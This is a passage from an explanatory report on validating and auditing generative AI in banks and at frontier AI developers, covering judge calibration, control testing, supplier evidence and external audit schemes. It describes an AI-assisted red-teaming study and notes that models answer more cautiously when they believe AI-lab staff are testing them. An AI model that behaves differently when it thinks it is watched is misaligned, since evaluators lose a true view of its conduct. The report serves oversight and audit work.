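The corrected figure looks more precise than it is, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues derive a variance for the corrected rate. Rewritten for failures, it is approximately

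$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + p^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_b} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_g}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers the model graded, and $m_b$ and $m_g$ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. With 3,000 graded answers and a calibration set of 50 bad and 200 good ones, the 95% interval around 2.6% runs from zero to about 5%. The uncertainty about specificity is responsible for 86% of the variance. Most of the assistant's answers are good, so a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the result a great deal.

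If people graded 2,000 good answers instead of 200, the interval would shrink to between 1.3% and 3.8%. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot of perhaps 10 answers of each type to find out which type needs more human grading. In this example, the good answers would need more, although validators might instinctively spend their time on the failures.

The correction also fails when a grader flags answers at random, because $Se + Sp = 1$ and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when $Se + Sp$ is close to 1, the result becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply.

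The formula also assumes that the grader is as accurate on everything else it grades as it is on the calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether paired items from different reviewers were similar. The model agreed with human labels on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, and list the assumption of constant accuracy as a limitation. A bank would have the same problem if it calibrated its grader on fee questions and then used it on disputed transactions.

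If the grader flags nothing, the validators can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, but they must allow for missed failures. If the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and flags none of 300 independent cases, the bound is about $1\%/0.8$, or 1.25%, which means up to roughly 2,500 bad answers a month. Lower sensitivity raises the bound, and a grader that never detects a failure supports no bound.

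Zhang and colleagues found a case close to that extreme, in which the quality gate on the coffee-ordering assistant flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The grading model had noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but the developers had never connected its scores to the gate, which reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. Validators can catch this kind of fault by planting known bad answers and checking that the final result records each one as a failure.

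Calibration also depends on the people who grade the sample. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites an experiment by Messer and colleagues in computing education. The 28 graders shared a marking scheme but hardly agreed with one another, and were inconsistent even when they re-marked work they had already graded. Graders should agree more easily on whether a fee matches a tariff than on the quality of a student's work, but whether an answer was misleading is less clear-cut. It helps to have two people grade each calibration answer separately and a third settle disagreements. If the first two often disagree, the definition of failure probably needs rewriting.

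### Auditors who work with AI

AI can also help people look for failures. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students at an American university, most of them new to red teaming, to find faults in a shopping assistant. Each student worked alone for 12 minutes and with AI help for 12 minutes, and about half started alone. In the assisted session, one AI agent suggested attacks, a second pointed out possible failures in the conversation, and a third drafted the report, while the students made the final decisions.

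With AI help, the average success rate of the students' attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Without help, 11 of 248 attempts succeeded, compared with 51 of 310 with it. Thirty students did better with AI, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way. Individual students also tried more strategies with AI, averaging 3.3 instead of 2.5. As a group, however, they had already covered every strategy without help, so a bank with many testers might gain less variety than one with only a few.

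The shopping assistant was the same in both sessions, but the success rate more than tripled. An attack success rate therefore depends on the testers and their tools as well as on the system, which is another reason not to treat it as a failure rate. Some of the increase may also come from how the attacks were judged rather than from better attacks. The students decided for themselves whether an attack had worked, and in the assisted session they could see an AI's assessment when they decided. Park and colleagues suggest that future studies have experts judge the conversations without knowing which session they came from.

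The students relied heavily on what the AI wrote. It flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges, and in 96% of those the student recorded the same category of failure. The students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted that with AI help "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The students didn't accept everything, since they counted only 51 attempts as successful. But the AI raised many false alarms, or at least flagged many exchanges that the students didn't consider successful attacks, and its categories and wording still went into the record.

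Students in a 12-minute exercise have less reason to be careful than a validator whose name goes on a report, and the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model well behind today's best. The concern still applies, because validators also work to deadlines and a better model's drafts would be more tempting to accept. A bank can have its validators record their own verdict before they see the AI's, and can give a second person a sample of the transcripts without any AI assessment.

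Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI in online retail. The practitioners wanted to be able to replay a successful attack after a fix to see whether it still worked. For a bank, that means saving the whole conversation and the settings, and adding the attack to the tests it runs after every change. The validators should also try new variations of the attack, because the owner may have blocked only the exact wording in the report.

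## Independent validation and internal audit

The tests described so far measure how often a system gives wrong answers, but reviewers also need to test the people and procedures that banks rely on to catch those answers before they reach customers. Suppose a bank uses a language model to draft replies to customers who dispute a fee, and a member of staff must approve each letter before it goes out. The complaints department owns the system and runs the approval step every day. Validators test the drafts and challenge the department's view that approval is a strong enough safeguard. Internal auditors check both groups' work, including whether staff read the letters, whether the validators tested the version that the bank launched, and whether anyone fixed the faults they found.

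An auditor who only repeats the validators' tests gives the board a second opinion on the drafts without assessing the bank's validation. Auditors also can't credibly audit an approval step they helped design.

### Testing a control in two steps

Auditors first check whether the control, as designed, would catch the errors it should catch if everyone followed the procedure. For the fee letters, an auditor would read the procedure, sit with an approver and follow one letter from the complaint to the post. The design fails if a "send all" button skips the approval screen. It also fails if the screen shows the draft without the customer's account and the tariff, because the approver can then judge only whether the letter reads well. Approvers also need enough time to check each letter properly, which the clerk in the earlier example, with nine seconds for each payment, did not have.

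If the design is sound, the auditor tests whether the control worked over a period, say six months. The auditor takes the list of letters from the mailing system, because a letter that bypassed approval won't appear in the approval tool's records. If the mailing system shows 12,000 letters and the approval tool shows 11,965, the department has 35 letters to explain before the auditor begins sampling.

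The auditor then picks perhaps 60 letters at random, covering every month and every approver. For each letter, the auditor needs the complaint, account record, tariff in force that day, draft, final letter, prompt, model version, and a log showing who opened the draft, for how long, and what they changed. With these the auditor can re-perform the control by repeating the approver's check before looking at the approver's decision. Many banks couldn't supply these records. *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*, based on a Risk.net survey of 44 banks, also found that few review their prompt logs systematically.

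A clean sample is weak evidence that the approver read the drafts. If 2% of drafts contain an error, a sample of 60 letters will include only about one bad draft on average, and there is a 30% chance that it will include none. In that case, an approver who approved everything without reading it would still pass the auditor's test.

An auditor can get better evidence by planting errors. Suppose the auditor adds 40 faulty drafts to the queue, arranges to intercept them before posting, and finds that approvers catch 28. At that 30% miss rate, about 72 of the 240 faulty drafts expected among 12,000 would reach customers. The planted errors should resemble real ones from the validators' tests, because an absurd fee is easier to spot than last year's fee in a fluent sentence.

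Auditors can also use the logs to detect rubber-stamping. Warning signs include approvals within a few seconds, long letters approved as quickly as short ones, bursts of approvals just before the end of a shift, and approvers who never open the customer's account. A low rate of edits is ambiguous, because the drafts may be good. It is more informative when the auditor knows the drafts were bad, for example in a week when the system was still using an old tariff. If approvers changed no more letters that week than in any other, they probably weren't checking the fees.

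WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five banks use tools to formally monitor whether human review of generative AI works. These include four of the six global systemically important banks (those whose failure could damage the world's financial system) that responded. Banks that monitor this track measures such as how many errors reviewers detect and how many cases they escalate.

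### From risks to testable controls

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) helps auditors work out which controls a system should have. COSO is a body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Its 2013 framework divides internal control into five components: the control environment (such as ownership and training), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. The new guidance keeps these components and sorts uses of generative AI into eight types by what the system does: extracting data, transforming data, processing transactions, coordinating multi-step work, forecasting and judgement, monitoring, summarising, and working with people through chat. For each type, it lists typical risks, controls for each component, measurements, and documents an auditor could ask to see.

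COSO's premise is that outputs are "claims requiring validation". The table lists four of COSO's examples, and the last column adds a test that an auditor might run for each.

| What could go wrong | COSO's control | Possible audit test |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant puts unpublished product plans into draft customer emails | Filters on prompts; no draft leaves the firm without human review | Plant a confidential detail; try to send a draft without review |
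| A tool that finds termination clauses in contracts does badly on scanned faxes | Send documents with low confidence scores to a person | Check the routing of a sample of faxes; re-read some with high scores |
| A tool that estimates unbilled expenses misses a supplier's switch from monthly to quarterly billing | Alerts for changed patterns; a review at each month-end | Feed in a changed pattern; inspect the month-end reviews |
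| Someone lowers the confidence score at which an agent records a match in the accounts by itself | Approval by several people, then sampling | Compare every change in the system's log with the approvals |

Several of these controls depend on a confidence score. The auditor should check that errors cluster among the low scores, because a fax that the model gets wrong but scores highly will not reach the reviewer. COSO's cases illustrate how to design a control, but they don't show how well it works because they give no error rates.

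Some of the suggested measurements are also weak. For example, the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off would be 100% in a department where reviewers approve everything without reading it. The percentage of AI summaries that reviewers corrected is more useful to an auditor, provided that the auditor also knows how many needed correcting.

COSO's distinction between reliance and non-reliance on AI helps determine how much evidence to keep. In controls over financial reporting, a manager relies on the AI if they approve an accounting entry after seeing only the AI's match, but not if they redo the match on all the items or a sample. Reliance requires records of the prompt, configuration and model version, the reason for the choice of sample, and how staff resolved exceptions. The same distinction is useful for fee letters, though they aren't financial reporting. If approvers read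 an AI summary instead of the complaint itself, the auditor has to test the summaries as well as the letters.

The US Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework as NIST's general AI risk management framework adapted for finance. The law firm ZwillGen, in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), dates the release to 19 February and describes the framework as non-binding, but expects examiners and internal auditors to refer to it.

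The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms, publishes the FS AI RMF, which more than 100 financial organisations helped develop. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), the framework contains 230 control objectives: 81 on governing AI, 47 on mapping its uses and risks, 59 on measuring them and 43 on managing them. A reference guide gives five example controls for each objective, 1,150 in all, with examples of evidence that the controls work.

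A firm fills in a questionnaire to find out which objectives apply. At the "initial" stage of adoption 21 apply, and at the "embedded" stage all 230 do. A bank that sends AI-drafted letters to customers would already be past the second stage, "minimal", which covers non-critical uses that don't face the public. But the stage describes the whole firm, so it can't replace a risk tier for each use. An auditor can use the list to notice a missing control that nobody at the bank had thought of, such as a plan for a supplier's failure. However, a bank could collect documents for all 230 objectives without finding out whether its approvers read the letters. KPMG, which contributed to the framework and sells help with applying it, calls the framework's examples illustrative.

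### What carries over from model validation

Before generative AI, banks had a well-tested routine for validating models. Validators examined whether a model was conceptually sound, compared its forecasts with outcomes, and monitored it in use. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance* points out that this routine assumes the same inputs produce a stable, repeatable output.

A validator can read a credit model's equation and ask whether each variable belongs in it, but a language model has no equation that a person could usefully read, and its supplier seldom discloses the training data. The validator can still examine the design of the surrounding system: which documents it searches, what happens when the search finds nothing, and whether the task needs a language model at all. COSO advises firms to ask that last question before they assess any other risk. For the fee letters, ordinary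 software could calculate and insert the refund, leaving the model to write only the explanation.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is harder to apply to generative AI. A letter explaining a fee contains no forecast, so no later event shows whether it was right. People have to supply correct answers for comparison or check the letter against its sources. Such checks are easier in systems that retrieve documents before they answer. Breeden, who writes on model risk in banking, argues that these systems allow techniques similar to those used for traditional financial models. If a generative system produces a forecast, such as one for sales, validators can still compare it with the outcome.

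Validators can still use sensitivity analysis, in which they change an input slightly and watch the output, but in a different form. For example, they can reword a complaint without changing its facts and check whether the letter still reaches the same decision. In *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, Maheshwari proposes measures of this kind, including how much outputs vary with the prompt and how closely they agree with human judgement. Validators need both measures because a stable answer may still be wrong. Monitoring needs the least adaptation, although it has to keep pace with the supplier's updates.

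### The dispute over formal validation

Bankers disagree about whether this adapted routine should be compulsory. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026), a Risk.net commentary, reports that most banks classified Microsoft's Copilot assistant as a productivity tool rather than a model when they gave it to staff, so it didn't need validation before launch. At least two large American banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated generative models by default, including assistants such as Copilot. Both approaches predate April 2026, when US regulators replaced their model-risk guidance and left generative AI out of the new version.

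Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, wants banks to classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and to validate them formally before deployment. By contrast, the unnamed head of AI at a large global bank says, "You cannot validate a foundation model." Sharma accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense, and that banks can't validate generative applications exhaustively. Banks would therefore also need a library of approved prompts and human review, which Sharma calls the most important control against fabricated answers. Sharma sees validation as a way to identify the weaknesses that these other controls have to cover.

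Sharma's *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* (2026) includes a pilot on 100 excerpts from public documents about financial risk. The rate of fabricated answers fell from 14.2% to 3.1% with a package of governance measures in place. This supports the claim that controls can help, but the pilot doesn't isolate what formal validation contributes. The pilot used a fixed 2023 version of GPT-4 so that changes in the model wouldn't affect the results, but in practice those changes are one of validators' main problems. A rate of 14.2% is also impossible if each of the 100 excerpts was counted once, so the pilot must have counted something smaller, such as single statements, or run excerpts more than once. Results from the same excerpt are likely to resemble one another.

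The two sides are partly talking about different things. Nobody can show that a foundation model is fit for every purpose, but the bank can set a pass mark for fee letters and test against it, which favours Sharma on applications. Copilot is harder to validate because staff can ask it for almost anything, so there is no single purpose to test. A bank could validate a few common uses, such as summarising meetings, and forbid or closely restrict riskier ones. Limiting staff to an approved prompt library would make testing easier still, but they would lose much of the flexibility that made the assistant attractive. Applying the full procedure to every internal draft would not be worth the effort, but it would be worse to exempt a system that writes to customers because it is labelled a "productivity tool".

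### Certifying a tool for one use

The FRC's guidance for audit firms shows what validating an application can involve. Audit firms often certify a tool before their staff use it on clients' accounts. The firm itself grants this certification, which covers one tool in one use case, so certifying a tool for summarising board minutes doesn't cover using it to read leases.

An audit firm usually evaluates a generative AI tool in three parts. It first examines the inputs, including standard prompts and any documents the tool retrieves. It then examines how the components fit together and, where possible, their internal logic. Finally, it tests the outputs on ordinary cases, edge cases, a diverse range of others, and known weak points. Audit firms can seldom see a language model's training data or inspect its logic. The FRC doesn't treat this as a bar to using the model, but says it may affect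 how much testing the firm needs. If staff write their own prompts, central testing gives less confidence, and the firm may need to review the outputs more thoroughly.

How many errors the firm can tolerate depends on how people use the output. In one of the FRC's hypothetical examples, a tool summarises board minutes, but the auditor must still read the minutes, so the tool can pass with some errors. In another, a tool scores contracts for the risk that a company has misstated its revenue, and the auditors examine those above a threshold. Nobody checks each contract's classification, so the firm has to rely on test results to judge how well the tool performs in use. The firm can compensate for some errors by lowering the threshold, which sends more contracts to the auditors.

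The assumption about human review is the weak point. Suppose the minutes tool omits 5% of important items. An auditor who reads the minutes carefully and catches 90% of the omissions leaves 0.5% of important items undetected. An auditor who skims them because the summary looks complete might catch only 20% of the omissions, leaving 4% of important items undetected. The FRC warns about this tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, known as automation bias, and recommends training. A firm would do better to measure the catch rate as well, as a bank can with planted letters.

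A trial release is a good opportunity to compare a tool's results with those of the normal procedure. The FRC says that firms may give a tool to a few teams before full certification, and that these teams often carry out the normal procedure in full alongside it. A firm may need to recertify the tool later if an update alters its performance, its use changes, faults appear or enough time passes.

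### Auditing the companies that build the models

Internal audit is routine at banks but much less developed at the companies that build the most capable AI models. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that outside checks at these companies mostly concern particular models or security certificates. They found little evidence that the checks cover how the whole company manages risk. The paper divides possible audits into three levels. A model-level audit examines what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. A system-level audit covers the surrounding defences, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit examines who decides on a release, what they know and whether anyone can overrule them.

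| Level | How quickly the assurance goes out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fast | High | High |
| System | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three together | Slowly | High | Medium |

Model-level assurance goes out of date fastest because people keep inventing ways around a model's safeguards and the company keeps changing the model. Model-level audits also need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Governance audits are cheap because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, but they can miss technical failures altogether. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but hadn't fixed known security holes that attackers then used.

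These ratings are based on argument and earlier literature, not on measurements of how long audits took or what they cost. The low decay rating for governance assurance looks optimistic for fast-growing companies. The paper notes that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that growth like this can disrupt reporting lines well before the next annual audit. Combining the levels doesn't stop decay. A review of the board's decisions won't reveal a new way to defeat a filter, although it may show whether anyone at the company is looking for one.

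A yearly model audit would miss most major releases, which Gomez and colleagues put at about 110 days apart. They suggest annual audits for governance and stable systems, and more frequent ones for fast-changing areas after an incident or an unexpected jump in capability. An unscheduled review can give limited assurance in six to eight weeks, but that is still up to half the time between releases.

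### When the reviewer is an employee

Outsiders have some reason to doubt internal reviewers, because the company that pays them may want to launch the product they are reviewing. It helps if reviewers report to the board and their pay does not depend on the product's success. Gomez and colleagues add that engineers who become auditors need a cooling-off period before they audit controls they helped design.

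A board can look for signs of real independence by comparing draft findings with final ones to see whether serious problems were downgraded to minor after a meeting with the system's owner. It can also ask who can cut the validators' budget and what happened the last time they objected to a launch. Validators who have never vetoed a launch may still be independent, because owners may have fixed the problems first, but there should then be records of systems that changed after the validators objected.

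Independent reviewers may still lack the skill or time. ProSight's *Professionals assess practice under SR 11-7, durable themes for SR 26-2* describes a 2026 survey in which banks of all sizes said they had too few staff for model risk work. People with expertise in both auditing and language models are even scarcer, and they often work for the team under review.

Outside reviewers may bring skill and credibility, but they know less about the firm, and sharing secrets with them creates a security risk. When the evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit keeps control of the plan and brings in specialists for particular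 reviews. Firms can also change arrangements as they grow. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

A board can test its validators' skill directly, as auditors do with the people who approve letters. It can have an outside specialist plant ten realistic faults in a copy of the system, such as an outdated tariff or an excessive permission, and then ask the validators to review that copy. If they find only four, the board has good reason to doubt them the next time they report no serious problems, even if they are fully independent.

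## Relying on evidence from the model's supplier

A bank's validators and auditors can read its approval logs and question its staff, but they can't do the same at the company that built the language model. Most organisations that use generative AI rent the model and never see its training data or its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour). They depend on the supplier for information about anything they can't observe from outside. Suppose the card-servicing assistant from the earlier examples runs on a rented model, and the supplier sends the bank four kinds of document.

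| Document | Who produces it | What it covers, and when | What the bank still has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | One model, usually at the time of its release | That the assistant works with the bank's own prompt, data and tools |
| Outside evaluation before release | A specialist organisation or a government institute | Particular dangers, in the version that the developer provided | That it uses the same version, and that ordinary customers get correct answers |
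| Report on security controls | An accounting firm that the supplier hires | Controls over a named service, on one date or over some months | That the bank's own controls work, and that the answers are correct |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body that the supplier hires | How an organisation manages AI, normally for three years with yearly checks | Everything about the quality of this product's answers |

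### Reading the four documents

A system card is the developer's own safety report on a model. The list of known weaknesses is often the most useful part for a validator, because each weakness can become a test case. The card's figures are harder to use. If a card reports that the model invents an answer to 3% of factual questions, the bank can't assume the same rate for its assistant. Giving the model the current tariff should lower the rate, while a muddled set of product documents could raise it.

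In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside assessments of the most capable models as of December 2025. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, and many left out details of the methods. A reader of such a card can't tell how long the evaluators spent on the model. Most evaluators had only the access that any paying customer gets, and developers often updated a system without letting the evaluators reassess it.

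The timing of these evaluations is another weakness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo, which evaluates models itself, argues that this is too late to catch dangers that arise while the developer is using the model internally. The paper also lists models' awareness of being evaluated as a problem.

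Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the non-profit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the user worked at an AI lab. A bank should therefore write its own test questions the way customers write, without any sign that a tester is asking.

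The usual report on security controls is a SOC 2 report, a format created by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Buyers should check which controls customers must operate themselves, such as removing access when an employee leaves, and which subcontractors the accounting firm excluded. If it excluded the cloud company that hosts the model, the bank needs a report on that company too. Even a clean report provides little evidence that answers about fees are correct, because a secure service can return a wrong answer.

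ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe audits against the standard as checking whether management processes exist. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates that cover model development as well as products. Before awarding a certificate, a certification body might confirm that the developer has a procedure for assessing new models, that someone is responsible for it, and that staff keep the required records.

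A management system certificate is some evidence that a developer will deal with reported faults in an orderly way, provided that it covers the part of the company that supplies the bank. Certification does not test a particular product's answers, so a developer could follow its procedures faithfully, release a model that misreads fee tables, and keep its certificate.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a newer scheme that comes closer to testing the product. Offered jointly by the AICPA and the company AIUC, it combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai has an interest in praising the scheme because Desai's firm sells AI assurance, but quarterly tests clearly provide more information about an agent than a certificate for its maker's management. They can't cover a prompt, document or permission that the bank adds afterwards.

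### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine the developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would get deep access to non-public information, check each developer's claims, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information wouldn't be enough, because some details have to stay confidential and others need an expert to interpret them.

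The audits would cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. Auditors might find the public chatbot well controlled but never see a version with weaker filters that the company built for one customer. They might test the right model with a different filter setting from the one customers get. Or they might find the public service secure even though the company stores the model's weights so carelessly that a thief could take them and run the model without filters.

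The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Access | Duration | A conclusion it could support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | In three weeks of testing, the auditors found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000 to $600,000 |
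| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the model's internals; samples of logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | Months at least | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Several years | The auditors can see every major training run, and found no undisclosed run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
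| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several teams | Continuous | The company kept to agreed limits on training dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues accept that such work wouldn't count as an audit under the standards of some other professions. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they have checked themselves, though they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 audits should uncover most concealment, and AAL-4 audits are meant to detect deliberate deception by a company with plenty of money and skill. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3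 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

AAL-2 is the first level that would help deployers know whether the model auditors examined is the one the company has deployed, because its auditors check this. Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders can't confirm it from what suppliers publish.

Even an AAL-4 audit wouldn't show that a bank's assistant quotes the right fees. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with 300 recent AI incidents. The incidents that didn't fit included cases without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. A wrong card fee would probably fall outside the audits for the same reason. The proposal focuses on developers because an improvement by one developer can benefit many products,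 and it calls for separate checks of how organisations use the models.

### Cost, secrecy and the supply of auditors

One objection to these audits is their cost. Brundage and colleagues reply that automation could reduce it, that auditors can reuse the systems they set up for the first audit, and that cheaper levels are enough where an auditor's mistake would do less damage. They add that many customers can rely on the same audit. If 500 banks each spent $300,000 evaluating the same model, they would spend $150 million, mostly on repeating one another's work. Sharing an audit answers the objection well for the largest developers, but less well for small ones, which have fewer customers to share the cost. Desai warns that expensive assurance could leave small developers out altogether.

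Developers also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or details that would help criminals. The proposal borrows a solution from company mergers, where a separate team examines confidential files under strict rules, and suggests that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. It also mentions technology that lets each side keep its secrets during a test, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried it only on small systems that weren't in production. The developer's board would get the full audit report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

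Critics see the greatest risk in the summary. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that a developer with the right to hold material back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, since a report with every detail of a security hole would help attackers. It would be better for the auditor to state whether the developer removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on the removed material. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration.

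The shortage of auditors is the hardest objection to answer. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and these experts can earn far more building models. The proposal would let a lead auditor combine specialists from several organisations, train academics, and accredit auditors at different grades. It would also give auditors some legal protection, because a small firm might otherwise turn down the riskiest clients for fear of being sued. These measures could work over several years, but demand for auditors is already rising.

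### What has changed since January 2026

Miles Brundage launched a think tank, AVERI, alongside the proposal. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he says it plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become the main auditor. On 6 July, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI models. The law applies to large frontier developers and is described in DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). There is no federal equivalent, although a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, includes a section on audits by independent organisations.

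In September, six companies signed a White House accord promising to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified or what counts as independent, so a company could keep its promise with either a thorough audit or a superficial one. The companies also hire their own auditors, which Brundage and colleagues say has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries.

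Two more METR reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much the terms of access can vary. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published in November, also drew on extensive non-public data. For this review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

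The November review concerned the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review can help a bank judge how candidly the developer assesses its own models, but it is less useful for judging the model the bank uses in November, because it came out 113 days after the date it covers. Gomez and colleagues estimated roughly the same gap between major releases, so the bank may already be using a newer model.

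Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. This access meets Chiodo's demand that auditors be able to talk to staff, but he also warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for being close to effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned on the dangers of advanced AI.

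### Who answers for a rented model

These audits do not relieve the deployer of responsibility. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that, under new guidelines from Singapore's MAS, a financial institution is accountable for the AI in the services it delivers, even if a third party developed, operates or provides it.

The chain of suppliers can be long. A bank might buy its card assistant from a software firm, which rents a model from a developer, which runs the model on a cloud company's servers. If the assistant quotes the wrong fee, the customer complains to the bank. The bank may be able to claim its losses from the software firm, but it still has to resolve the customer's complaint and explain to its supervisor why it thought the assistant was ready.

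The bank usually has a contract only with the software firm, so it may have no right to ask the developer for anything. It may also receive evidence about the wrong company. For example, the software firm might include the developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in its sales documents, although the software firm itself is not certified. A reviewer can draw the chain of companies, note what each one does and which data it receives, and attach each document to the company and service it covers, to see which companies have no evidence.

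The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) describes how to audit organisations that use other companies' AI. Under the guidelines, auditors should confirm that the customer doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits, and that an independent assessment covers the customer's own settings and use at least once a year. They should also check that the customer requests assurance documents from model developers, application providers and the firms in between.

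### Contract terms and acceptance tests

A bank has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. The table lists terms the bank could ask for, with illustrative time limits, and ways to check whether the supplier keeps to them.

| Subject | What to ask for | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Version changes | A fixed version, 60 days' notice of its replacement, and use of both versions in the meantime | Rehearse going back to the old version |
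| Logs | The time, model version, request and response for every call | Pick 50 conversations from the bank's records and find them in the supplier's |
| Subcontractors | Names, countries and the data each receives, with notice of any addition | Compare the list with the companies excluded from the security report |
| Faults | Notice of serious faults within 72 hours, and evidence that each fix works | Replay the conversations that failed |
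| Assurance documents | Full reports, including failed controls, under a confidentiality agreement | Match company names, services and dates with the contract |
| Access for reviewers | Answers to questions from the bank's auditors and its supervisor | Send a real question before launch and time the reply |

The notice period should be long enough for the bank to test the new version. The 250 hours of grading in the earlier example would take three full-time graders just over two weeks, not counting the time to investigate failures or change prompts. With only a week's notice, the bank would have to switch before it finished testing.

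These acceptance tests are the bank's own check on whether a version is good enough for its use. The first version has to meet the failure limits that the bank has set for the assistant. For a replacement, the bank can also put the same questions to the old and new versions, with the same prompt, documents and tools. Suppose it asks 1,000 unrelated questions. The new version fails on 12 that the old one answered correctly, and the old version fails on 4 that the new one answered correctly. The other 984 questions don't help to show which is better, because the versions either both passed or both failed. If the versions were equally reliable, each of the 16 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of at least 12 going against the new version would be

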